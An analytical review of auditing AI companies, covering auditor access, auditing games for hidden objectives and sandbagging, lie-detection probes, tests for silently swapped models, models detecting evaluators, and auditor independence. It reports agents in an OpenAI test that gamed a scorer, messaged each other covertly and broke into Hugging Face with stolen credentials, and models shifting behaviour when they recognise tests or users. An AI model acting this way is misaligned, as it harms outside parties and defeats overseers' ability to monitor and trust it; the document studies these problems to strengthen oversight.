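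Hurel and colleagues examined the security objection in more detail, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. They rated the ability to change a model's weights or safety controls as the most dangerous kind of access, and ordinary querying as among the least. A company that allows only querying, or black-box access, reduces the risk of copying but doesn't eliminate it, because a competitor can train its own model on huge numbers of answers from the company's model. OpenAI has said that DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

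The controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend are mostly standard in computer security, which makes it harder for companies to defend refusing access outright on security grounds. The auditor works in a sealed environment that exports nothing, on hardware that protects the weights, and the company logs each session. Auditors get only the access their tests require, and their credentials expire automatically when the audit ends. The risk ratings, however, are expert judgements rather than counts of real incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them only indicative. When they published in May 2026, there was no shared international standard for such access, so companies and auditors were still working out the terms case by case.

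These replies work less well for privacy. An auditor who reads users' chats learns private information about them, even in a secure room. The company can remove names, supply a small sample, or let the auditor's program count failures and return only the totals. These steps reduce what the auditor learns about users, but they may also hide what the auditor is looking for. Whether a chatbot gave someone in a crisis good advice often depends on the personal details that a careful company would remove.

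### Whether auditors with more access find more

Researchers can test whether deeper access helps auditors by running an auditing game, in which they plant a problem in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave teams different access to a model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, but the team with only API access did not.

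This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference. Such a game is also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't search for it again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges the same problem in a later game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. With one team searching and only ten models, the researchers could not estimate how often any method would succeed. Several techniques looked promising only when the researchers tried them after the game, knowing the answers. Games like these are much more useful for showing how a method can fail than for measuring how well it works.

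*AuditBench* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing the human team with an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The researchers implanted hidden behaviours in 56 language models, trained the models not to confess, and gave the agent different sets of tools. The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. White-box tools sometimes helped, but tools that performed well by themselves often failed to improve the agent's results.

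This result suggests that more access does not always produce a better audit. It may reflect the agent's limits more than the value of access, since an investigator who can't interpret activations gains little from having them. But real auditors also have limited skill, and a company gives up little by offering white-box access to a team that lacks the expertise to use it. Models were also easier to audit when researchers had implanted the behaviour through synthetic documents rather than demonstrations.

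### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues treated access as one of three resources, along with data and computing power, and measured how far each could make up for the others. They used probes, small neural networks trained to carry out an audit task, in place of human auditors. They varied how much of the audited system the probe could see, how many queries it had, and how large it was. They ran each combination 64 times.

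| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
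| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a model's input and its output. The classifiers are tiny programs that take five numbers and output yes or no, and the researchers trained them on artificial data. So two of the three tasks did not involve language models, and their results are better evidence of which resources matter for a type of question than of how many queries an audit of ChatGPT would need.

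In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to more of the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it more precisely by collecting more outputs. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a standard error of up to 0.1 with 50 yes-or-no answers per group, and up to 0.01 with 5,000. An auditor can therefore do a great deal to test whether a hiring tool favours men through an ordinary API, if the company allows enough queries.

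The manipulation task simulated a dishonest company that receives one input from the auditor but returns the classifier's response to a different one. For example, a lender might report the decision on a similar applicant who got the loan. The researchers chose the substitute input so that the decision changed but the classifier's confidence stayed about the same.

The detection score for this task was the chance that the probe would rate a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With only yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the detection score, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Extra queries stopped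 helping much after about 100.

No amount of data could replace access here, because a plausible "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. A careless cheat would be easier to catch, since the raw score alone allowed almost perfect detection when the researchers did not match the substitute's confidence.

For the lie-detection task, the researchers used conversations in which a language model judged whether a simple statement was true. Some system prompts included an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed that instruction and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the system prompt, and scored it the same way as in the manipulation task.

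The largest probe scored 0.86 on average across the four models when given only the text of 3,000 replies. Adding word probabilities raised the score to 0.90, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it to 0.98. Deeper layers contributed little more. Making the probe 25 times larger never raised the score by more than 0.035.

The trade between access and data differed from model to model. The table gives average scores for the largest probe.

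| Model | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 replies | One hidden layer as well, 100 replies | One hidden layer as well, 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

For Qwen, an auditor would do far better with 100 replies and access to the model's internals than with 3,000 replies alone. For Mistral, the extra replies were worth more than internal access, and for Gemma the choice made almost no difference. An access rule based on Qwen would therefore be wrong for Mistral. Goyal and colleagues recommend that regulators specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. This would also give auditors and companies more to negotiate over. For example, a company that won't reveal activations might agree to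 far more queries.

The study measures computing power only by the size of the probe, whereas a real auditor may spend most of the budget running the audited model through long tasks. It also leaves out other resources that matter in practice: time, documents and the freedom to choose the next question based on the last answer. The outside investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, for example, had six days and could not query the main model involved.

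Unlike real auditors, the researchers also knew which replies were lies and could train the probes on labelled examples. When they tested the probes on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user asked a multiple-choice question for a harmful purpose and the model lied by picking an answer it didn't believe. On these lies the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

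More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On Llama's multiple-choice lies, probes given only text and word probabilities scored 0.57, while probes that could see every available layer scored 0.49. When probes could see hidden layers, more training examples also lowered their average score on new kinds of lies. This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to deceive, which the activations can carry even though the probes never see the system prompt. Those traces would be absent if a model lied without such an instruction.

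## Whether the model that was audited is the model people use

An audit describes the system that answered the auditor, which may differ from the one the public uses. The provider may change the service after the audit, or run a different model from the one it names, such as a smaller one that costs less. The named model may also behave differently when it detects an audit. Repeating the audit would reveal later changes, but it could miss a substituted model, and a model that detects audits would probably distort the results again.

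### Tracking changes over time

In an early attempt to measure change, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these versions were publicly known to be different. The comparison could therefore show that updates affect behaviour, but not that a provider had changed a model while keeping its name.

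Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced model changes through APIs that return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a company serves a particular model, and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, because the hardware and the other requests being processed affect the arithmetic. The researchers therefore compared each run of 24 readings with the run before it, and flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

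In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, a little less than one per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, though this result covers OpenAI's API and not ChatGPT. All but three affected models with public weights, where customers might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

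The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it can't show what changed or whether the change matters. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. The method also needs the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Auditors can best use it to decide when to run fuller tests.

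Checking whether the audited model is the one people use would be simpler if providers announced every change and said which version each safety report describes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked whether nine providers do this. All nine offer dated or numbered versions through their APIs, but customers can often use a general name instead, and the model behind that name changes. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

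Safety reports have the same problem. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version produced the results. Only Anthropic named an exact version that customers could also request, but some of its figures were the highest scores from several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the system described in the report.

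One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. The absence of proof doesn't mean that any provider had swapped its model, but it leaves outsiders having to take the provider's word. Providers could do better. The hosting company Replicate, for example, labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from a file's contents that changes with even a tiny change to the file.

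Abraham and Bucknall also propose an answer to the unsettled question of how much a model must change before an audit finding no longer applies. A provider would repeat its safety evaluation if the model's abilities or refusals shifted by more than a set amount. It would update its documentation if answers to a fixed set of prompts drifted, and it would disclose any change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and concede that a provider could keep performance steady on the fixed prompts while the model changed elsewhere.

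*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that deployers run their own tests on each update and reject any update that fails. This works only if the provider keeps the old version available in the meantime.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

A provider can save money by serving a smaller model or by quantizing the right one, which means storing its weights less precisely. Mistakes can also change what customers get, and *Test Before You Deploy* mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests in one case.

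A single answer rarely shows which model wrote it, since a model chooses its words partly at random and seldom gives the same long answer twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers at once:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The auditor collects about ten continuations of each fragment from the service, and ten from a reference copy of the model.
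3. For any two continuations of the same fragment, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. This is their similarity.
4. The auditor calculates D = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the service's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples).
5. The auditor mixes the answers, deals them into two random piles and recalculates D, many times over. If the real D is larger than 95% of these, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

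Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 9. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9), or 8. If the service were running the reference model, mixed pairs would match at about as many positions as the other pairs, and D would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4% at a 5% false positive rate. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as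 GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Those services have surely changed since, and a difference doesn't establish a motive or show that the answers were worse.

The test requires only ordinary access to the provider's model, but it also needs reference answers known to come from the genuine model. Anyone can generate these for Llama by downloading its weights, but only OpenAI has the weights of its closed GPT models. An outsider can compare a closed model with its own earlier answers, which reveals a change but not whether the earlier model was the right one. An auditor who has examined the model inside the company could keep a sample of its answers as the reference.

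When a closed model has an official API, researchers can compare other sellers' versions against it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the provider doesn't sell them. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three closely. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A researcher who used one of these resellers might therefore have published another model's results as Gemini's.

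These figures don't cover official services. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence rather than proof, and they warn that passing the check during one period doesn't show that a reseller will serve the same model later.

A dishonest provider that recognised test questions could answer them with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* presents a method that avoids recognisable question patterns, but it also needs an authentic copy of the model for comparison. For models that use tools such as browsers, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical comparison to the model's choice of tool.

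Outside testers may also face a legal obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitive use broadly enough to discourage benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a clause of this kind, and its concerns included benchmarking, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test in good faith for research or auditing.

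### Requiring the provider to prove it

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can get stronger evidence than a statistical comparison. Cryptographic methods can prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. One such method takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model, according to Chauvin and colleagues, so a provider could not use it for every conversation.

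Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose proving only a small random selection of answers:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model. This is a code that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the provider from switching to another model later without detection.
2. Whenever the service answers a request, it records the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens, and sends the user a commitment to those records.
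3. The auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer would. Only after receiving an answer does the auditor reveal who they are and ask for a proof.
4. The provider reruns the request on the committed model, makes it choose the same tokens, and proves how far the new scores are from the recorded ones.

The scores never match exactly, because the service rounds its numbers more coarsely than the reference calculation does, but this rounding alone produces few large gaps. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the gap exceeded a chosen threshold at 0.017% of steps when the service ran the model as advertised. The share rose to 1.7% when the researchers quantized the model further, and to 11% when they substituted a model with 8 billion parameters.

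The number of proofs required follows from the rule of three. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the check detects only 1% of the affected answers. Each audited request then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider, so auditing 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. That number is the same whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion. In the experiments, the check detected at least 1.3% of the answers from quantized models and over 40% of those from substitute models.

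Keeping the records reduced the number of requests a service could handle by 0.3% to 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary answer, which is practical if the auditor asks for only a few thousand proofs. The prototype produced its proofs inside a protected area of a processor, so an auditor would have to trust that hardware. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need for that trust but would take far more computation.

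The guarantee also depends on why and how often a provider cheats. Guo and colleagues assume a provider that wants to save money, cheats on at least a tenth of requests and can't tell the auditor from other customers. If it cheated on one request in 1,000, with the other assumptions unchanged, the auditor would need about 300,000 proofs. The provider also has to install the system.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which requires less from the provider during the audit. The auditor prepares each model in advance so that the summaries of its reasoning favour a secret set of words. Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the secret set to test whether the named model wrote it. Passing the test is evidence only about the summary, because a service can generate the answer separately.

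All these tests check a model's identity, and a genuine model may still be unsafe. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 was the model OpenAI intended to serve, so it would have passed a perfect identity test. A proof about the model's calculations also does not show that the filters around it are the ones the auditor examined.

### When the model recognises who is asking

Even if the provider serves the right model and changes nothing, the model may behave differently with an auditor than with other people. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators "I think you're testing me" during a test for political sycophancy. Recognising a test may also make a model look worse. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it detects that nothing real is at stake. They found patterns in models'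 activations that corresponded to this awareness and were able to strengthen or weaken them, but an auditor would need white-box access to do the same.

A model may also recognise who is using it. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published a study of this, *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can include the user's account email address in the text that the model reads. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the name, email address and occupation given to Claude. They used 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the American public.

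The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Claude chose what to do in a dilemma and estimated how likely it was to act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. With well-known AI figures, its confidence in its own behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the general public, its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It refused borderline requests about as often with both groups. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, which suggests both the employer and the name had an effect.

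Some individuals produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's reported confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment. They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies, and reported confidence was lower for her on 22 of them.

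In a follow-up experiment that was closer to an audit, the researchers told Claude that an invented user's job was to test it for misaligned behaviour. Claude's confidence fell again, sometimes by more than it had for the famous names. But for some of these invented users, Claude mentioned evaluation in up to 48% of its responses, so someone reading its reasoning could have noticed.

When a model recognised a name, its reasoning was less informative. Older models often mentioned who the user was. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning records and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, but their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, told Krywko that researchers don't yet know how to solve this.

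An average shift of 1.5 points would rarely change an audit's conclusion. The study also measured mostly models' self-reports and grading, not whether they hid a dangerous ability, and early trials of some more clear-cut tasks found no effect. The more important finding is that a model can adjust to the person asking without its reasoning showing it. An auditor can check for this by running the same tests under an ordinary user's identity, but this will reveal only differences that those tests can measure.

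### Whether to sample real conversations

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, draws a stronger conclusion. He told Krywko that auditors can't rely on test environments alone and must find a way to sample the model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. The obvious way is to examine real users' past conversations with the model. Steinhardt is doubtful, because this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

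Chiodo wants an audit to provide a measurement that the model hasn't distorted, and real conversations provide one for behaviour that already occurs. Steinhardt wants a warning before anyone is hurt, which requires an auditor to create situations that no user has yet met. Neither method replaces the other, and comparing their results can be useful. If a failure is much more common in real conversations than in similar tests, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model recognises the tests.

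Sampling intrudes on more people's privacy when the failure is rarer. By the rule of three, an auditor who wants to show that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations needs 30,000 conversations without a failure. A person or a program would have to read all 30,000 of these private exchanges, with people who never agreed to take part in an audit. Asking for volunteers would solve the consent problem, but people who are hiding an illness or a crisis are probably the least likely to volunteer.

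### False evidence from providers and auditors

Real conversations usually come from the provider's own records, so the auditor must also trust that the provider has not altered them or left out the worst ones. Test answers can be false too. In the experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho, plausible substitutes could not be detected from yes-or-no outputs alone.

One defence is to make the provider commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will ask for. It then can't change them without detection, which is also the purpose of the tamper-evident logs at the highest assurance level. But the records could have been false from the start. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, trust only the answers that auditors collect themselves. This protects auditors from false documents but leaves them without internal evidence that could explain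 a result.

One study considers audits of a language model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a comment is toxic. The audit measures the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a "yes". A hospital or an employer has realistic cases to test, but often too few, and the law may forbid it to share them. So each organisation queries the model with its own cases and shares only four numbers: how many cases came from each group, and how many of those received a "yes". Adding up everyone's numbers gives the same result as one auditor would get with all the cases. The study also considers auditors who lie.

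But nobody can see the cases behind the numbers auditors report. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, the true difference was 23 percentage points, but adding two auditors who reported false numbers for the provider made the model appear fair. Discarding unusual reports would not solve the problem, because an honest hospital with unusual patients also sends unusual numbers, and the audit would not be representative without them.

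AUDITOPUS, the system that Biswas and colleagues propose, divides the audit into rounds and limits how many cases each auditor can report per round. It compares each auditor's reports with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor draws cases from the same collection every time, so the numbers stay fairly consistent. An auditor who keeps adjusting the numbers to steer the total produces inconsistent reports, which the others give less weight.

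In experiments with two datasets and two language models, this defence reduced the average error by up to 78% compared with having none. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair. Models close to the fairness limit were harder to judge because a small error could change the verdict.

Auditors can use AUDITOPUS to measure differences between groups, which they can calculate from simple counts, but not to judge whether a chatbot gave good advice to someone in distress. The method assumes that every auditor has prior approval, that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, and that the provider can't tell auditors' queries from anyone else's.

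## Who appoints, pays and can overrule the auditor

An AI company usually chooses its own auditor, negotiates what the audit will cover, and decides what the auditor may see. Auditors who depend on a company in these ways may do excellent work, but readers have less reason to believe a favourable report from them.

### How a company can influence an audit

A company can influence an audit through several separate decisions, and an auditor may be independent in some of them but not in others.

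A company that appoints its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Competent auditors may honestly differ in how strictly they would judge the same chatbot. If the company picks the most lenient of ten, the report will be more favorable than a typical one, even though nobody has lied. The auditors also know that the company will choose again next year, so the strict ones have a reason to be more lenient.

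Payment adds to this pressure. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, argues that auditors risk their reputation when they sign off on a company. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had approved Enron's books. But Andersen approved the books despite having a strong reputation to lose, at a time when it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

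A company can also limit the scope of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the main risks were outside that scope. Desai adds that an evaluator who helped design a company's controls is poorly placed to judge them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but both points are standard in financial auditing.

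An auditor's independence depends partly on access, because whoever supplies the evidence can select it, and a selection of genuine records can still mislead. A company that can edit or delay the report has influence even after the auditor has reached a conclusion. AI companies also pay well and recruit people with the skills that auditors need, so an auditor may hope to work for the company one day and have a reason not to embarrass it.

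### The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was running the agents in a test environment on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into a program through one specified weakness. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Agents given those programs looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, found a way to leave one another messages, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

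About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not meant for release. Most of the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking for the test. The case therefore gives little evidence about how chatbots treat their users, but it is a well-documented example of outsiders investigating an AI company.

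The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI chose the investigators and was not required to invite any. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not even trigger California's duty to report serious incidents. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire audit at the lowest assurance level. Free use gave the investigators no money to keep, so it is a weaker incentive than a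 fee, but they could not have done the work without it.

They needed the credits because nobody could read all the evidence in six days. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of this material, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. An auditor with no financial ties to a company can still depend on its product to interpret the evidence. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have caught them.

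The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three other subjects on METR's list:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
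- how training had produced the behaviour

It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators put its official start at 26 June, but nearly everything they read was from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May and went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the investigation's scope.

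The investigators' access improved as the work went on. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out in their drafts that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators could check this larger set without relying on OpenAI's word that it was complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

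They could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the events under different conditions.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without acknowledgement. They wrote that it had not. Readers can't check this statement, but having it is better than not, because the investigators would have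 had to lie or stay silent to hide a serious cut.

The investigators also disclosed a pressure that would not appear in any contract. METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

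A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could cut text, refuse future access or stop supplying free credits. The point about future access is hard to answer, and the investigators largely concede it. But the comment goes too far in claiming that the report was not independent "in any sense". The investigators got more evidence when they found the original evidence lacking, and they published findings that reflected badly on OpenAI's models.

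The report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI behaved. In late September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). None of the seven questions would have led the investigators to those warnings.

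The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and routinely investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. If the law required these investigations, investigators would have less reason to fear losing future work over a harsh report.

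### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a more permanent arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He would place outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify a slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the offer of access in September, a month before Anthropic announced that a METR team was starting.

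Amodei's reason is that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted from the essay in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator can notice what a company leaves out. The Hugging Face investigators had to ask for each dataset, so they could request only data they suspected existed. A team that had been at OpenAI since the spring might have heard about the message boards in May. A slowdown would also be hard to confirm from outside, because the most capable models may be ones that only staff use.

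Two critics told Krywko that evaluators who work alongside staff will lose their impartiality. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, said that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays then struggle to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

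Chiodo also believes that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given none. This makes the problem harder, because auditors who must spend months talking to staff will get to know them, whether or not they have a desk in the building. Rotating the evaluators would limit these friendships, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

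Neither critic offers evidence from AI companies, where embedded evaluation has barely begun. The Hugging Face report provides a little evidence. Its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI but still felt pressure to protect the relationship, because they were worried about losing access. An embedded team would have that worry as well as the friendships, so moving evaluators out of the building would remove only part of the pressure.

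The other dispute is about redaction. Anthropic would keep the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves any right to withhold information has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

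Amodei's rule is clear when a finding is only embarrassing or only secret, but the important findings may be both. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a new training method makes a model better at programming and more willing to deceive its users. The rule lets Anthropic remove details of the method, which is proprietary, but forbids it to remove the unfavourable conclusion. Someone has to decide how much of the conclusion still makes sense without the details, and Edwards is right to be wary if Anthropic makes that decision.

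Chiodo's position is too strict, though. Publishing details of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, so even a fully independent auditor should withhold them for a while. An outside arbitrator could rule on disputed cuts to the report, as Casper and colleagues suggest for disputes over access. The report could also state how many cuts the company made, why, and whether the evaluators agreed with each one.

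In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include testing and auditing, as well as embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. A legal requirement would fix the biggest weakness of the present arrangement, which is that Anthropic can end it.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

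The simplest remedy is disclosure. Desai recommends that assessors reveal relevant commercial relationships before they start and record how they handle conflicts of interest. This takes little effort, and without it readers could not judge the Hugging Face report. But disclosure does not remove the conflict, and readers have no good way to work out how far a $400,000 credit or the hope of future access has shifted a conclusion.

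Stronger rules forbid some relationships. In American financial auditing, the partner in charge of a company's audit must hand it to another partner after five years, and a member of the audit team must usually wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the company. A similar cooling-off period for AI auditors would weaken the incentive to please a future employer, but it would also make auditors harder to recruit. Chiodo says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and people with those skills may not accept a job that temporarily bars them from working for the leading companies afterwards.

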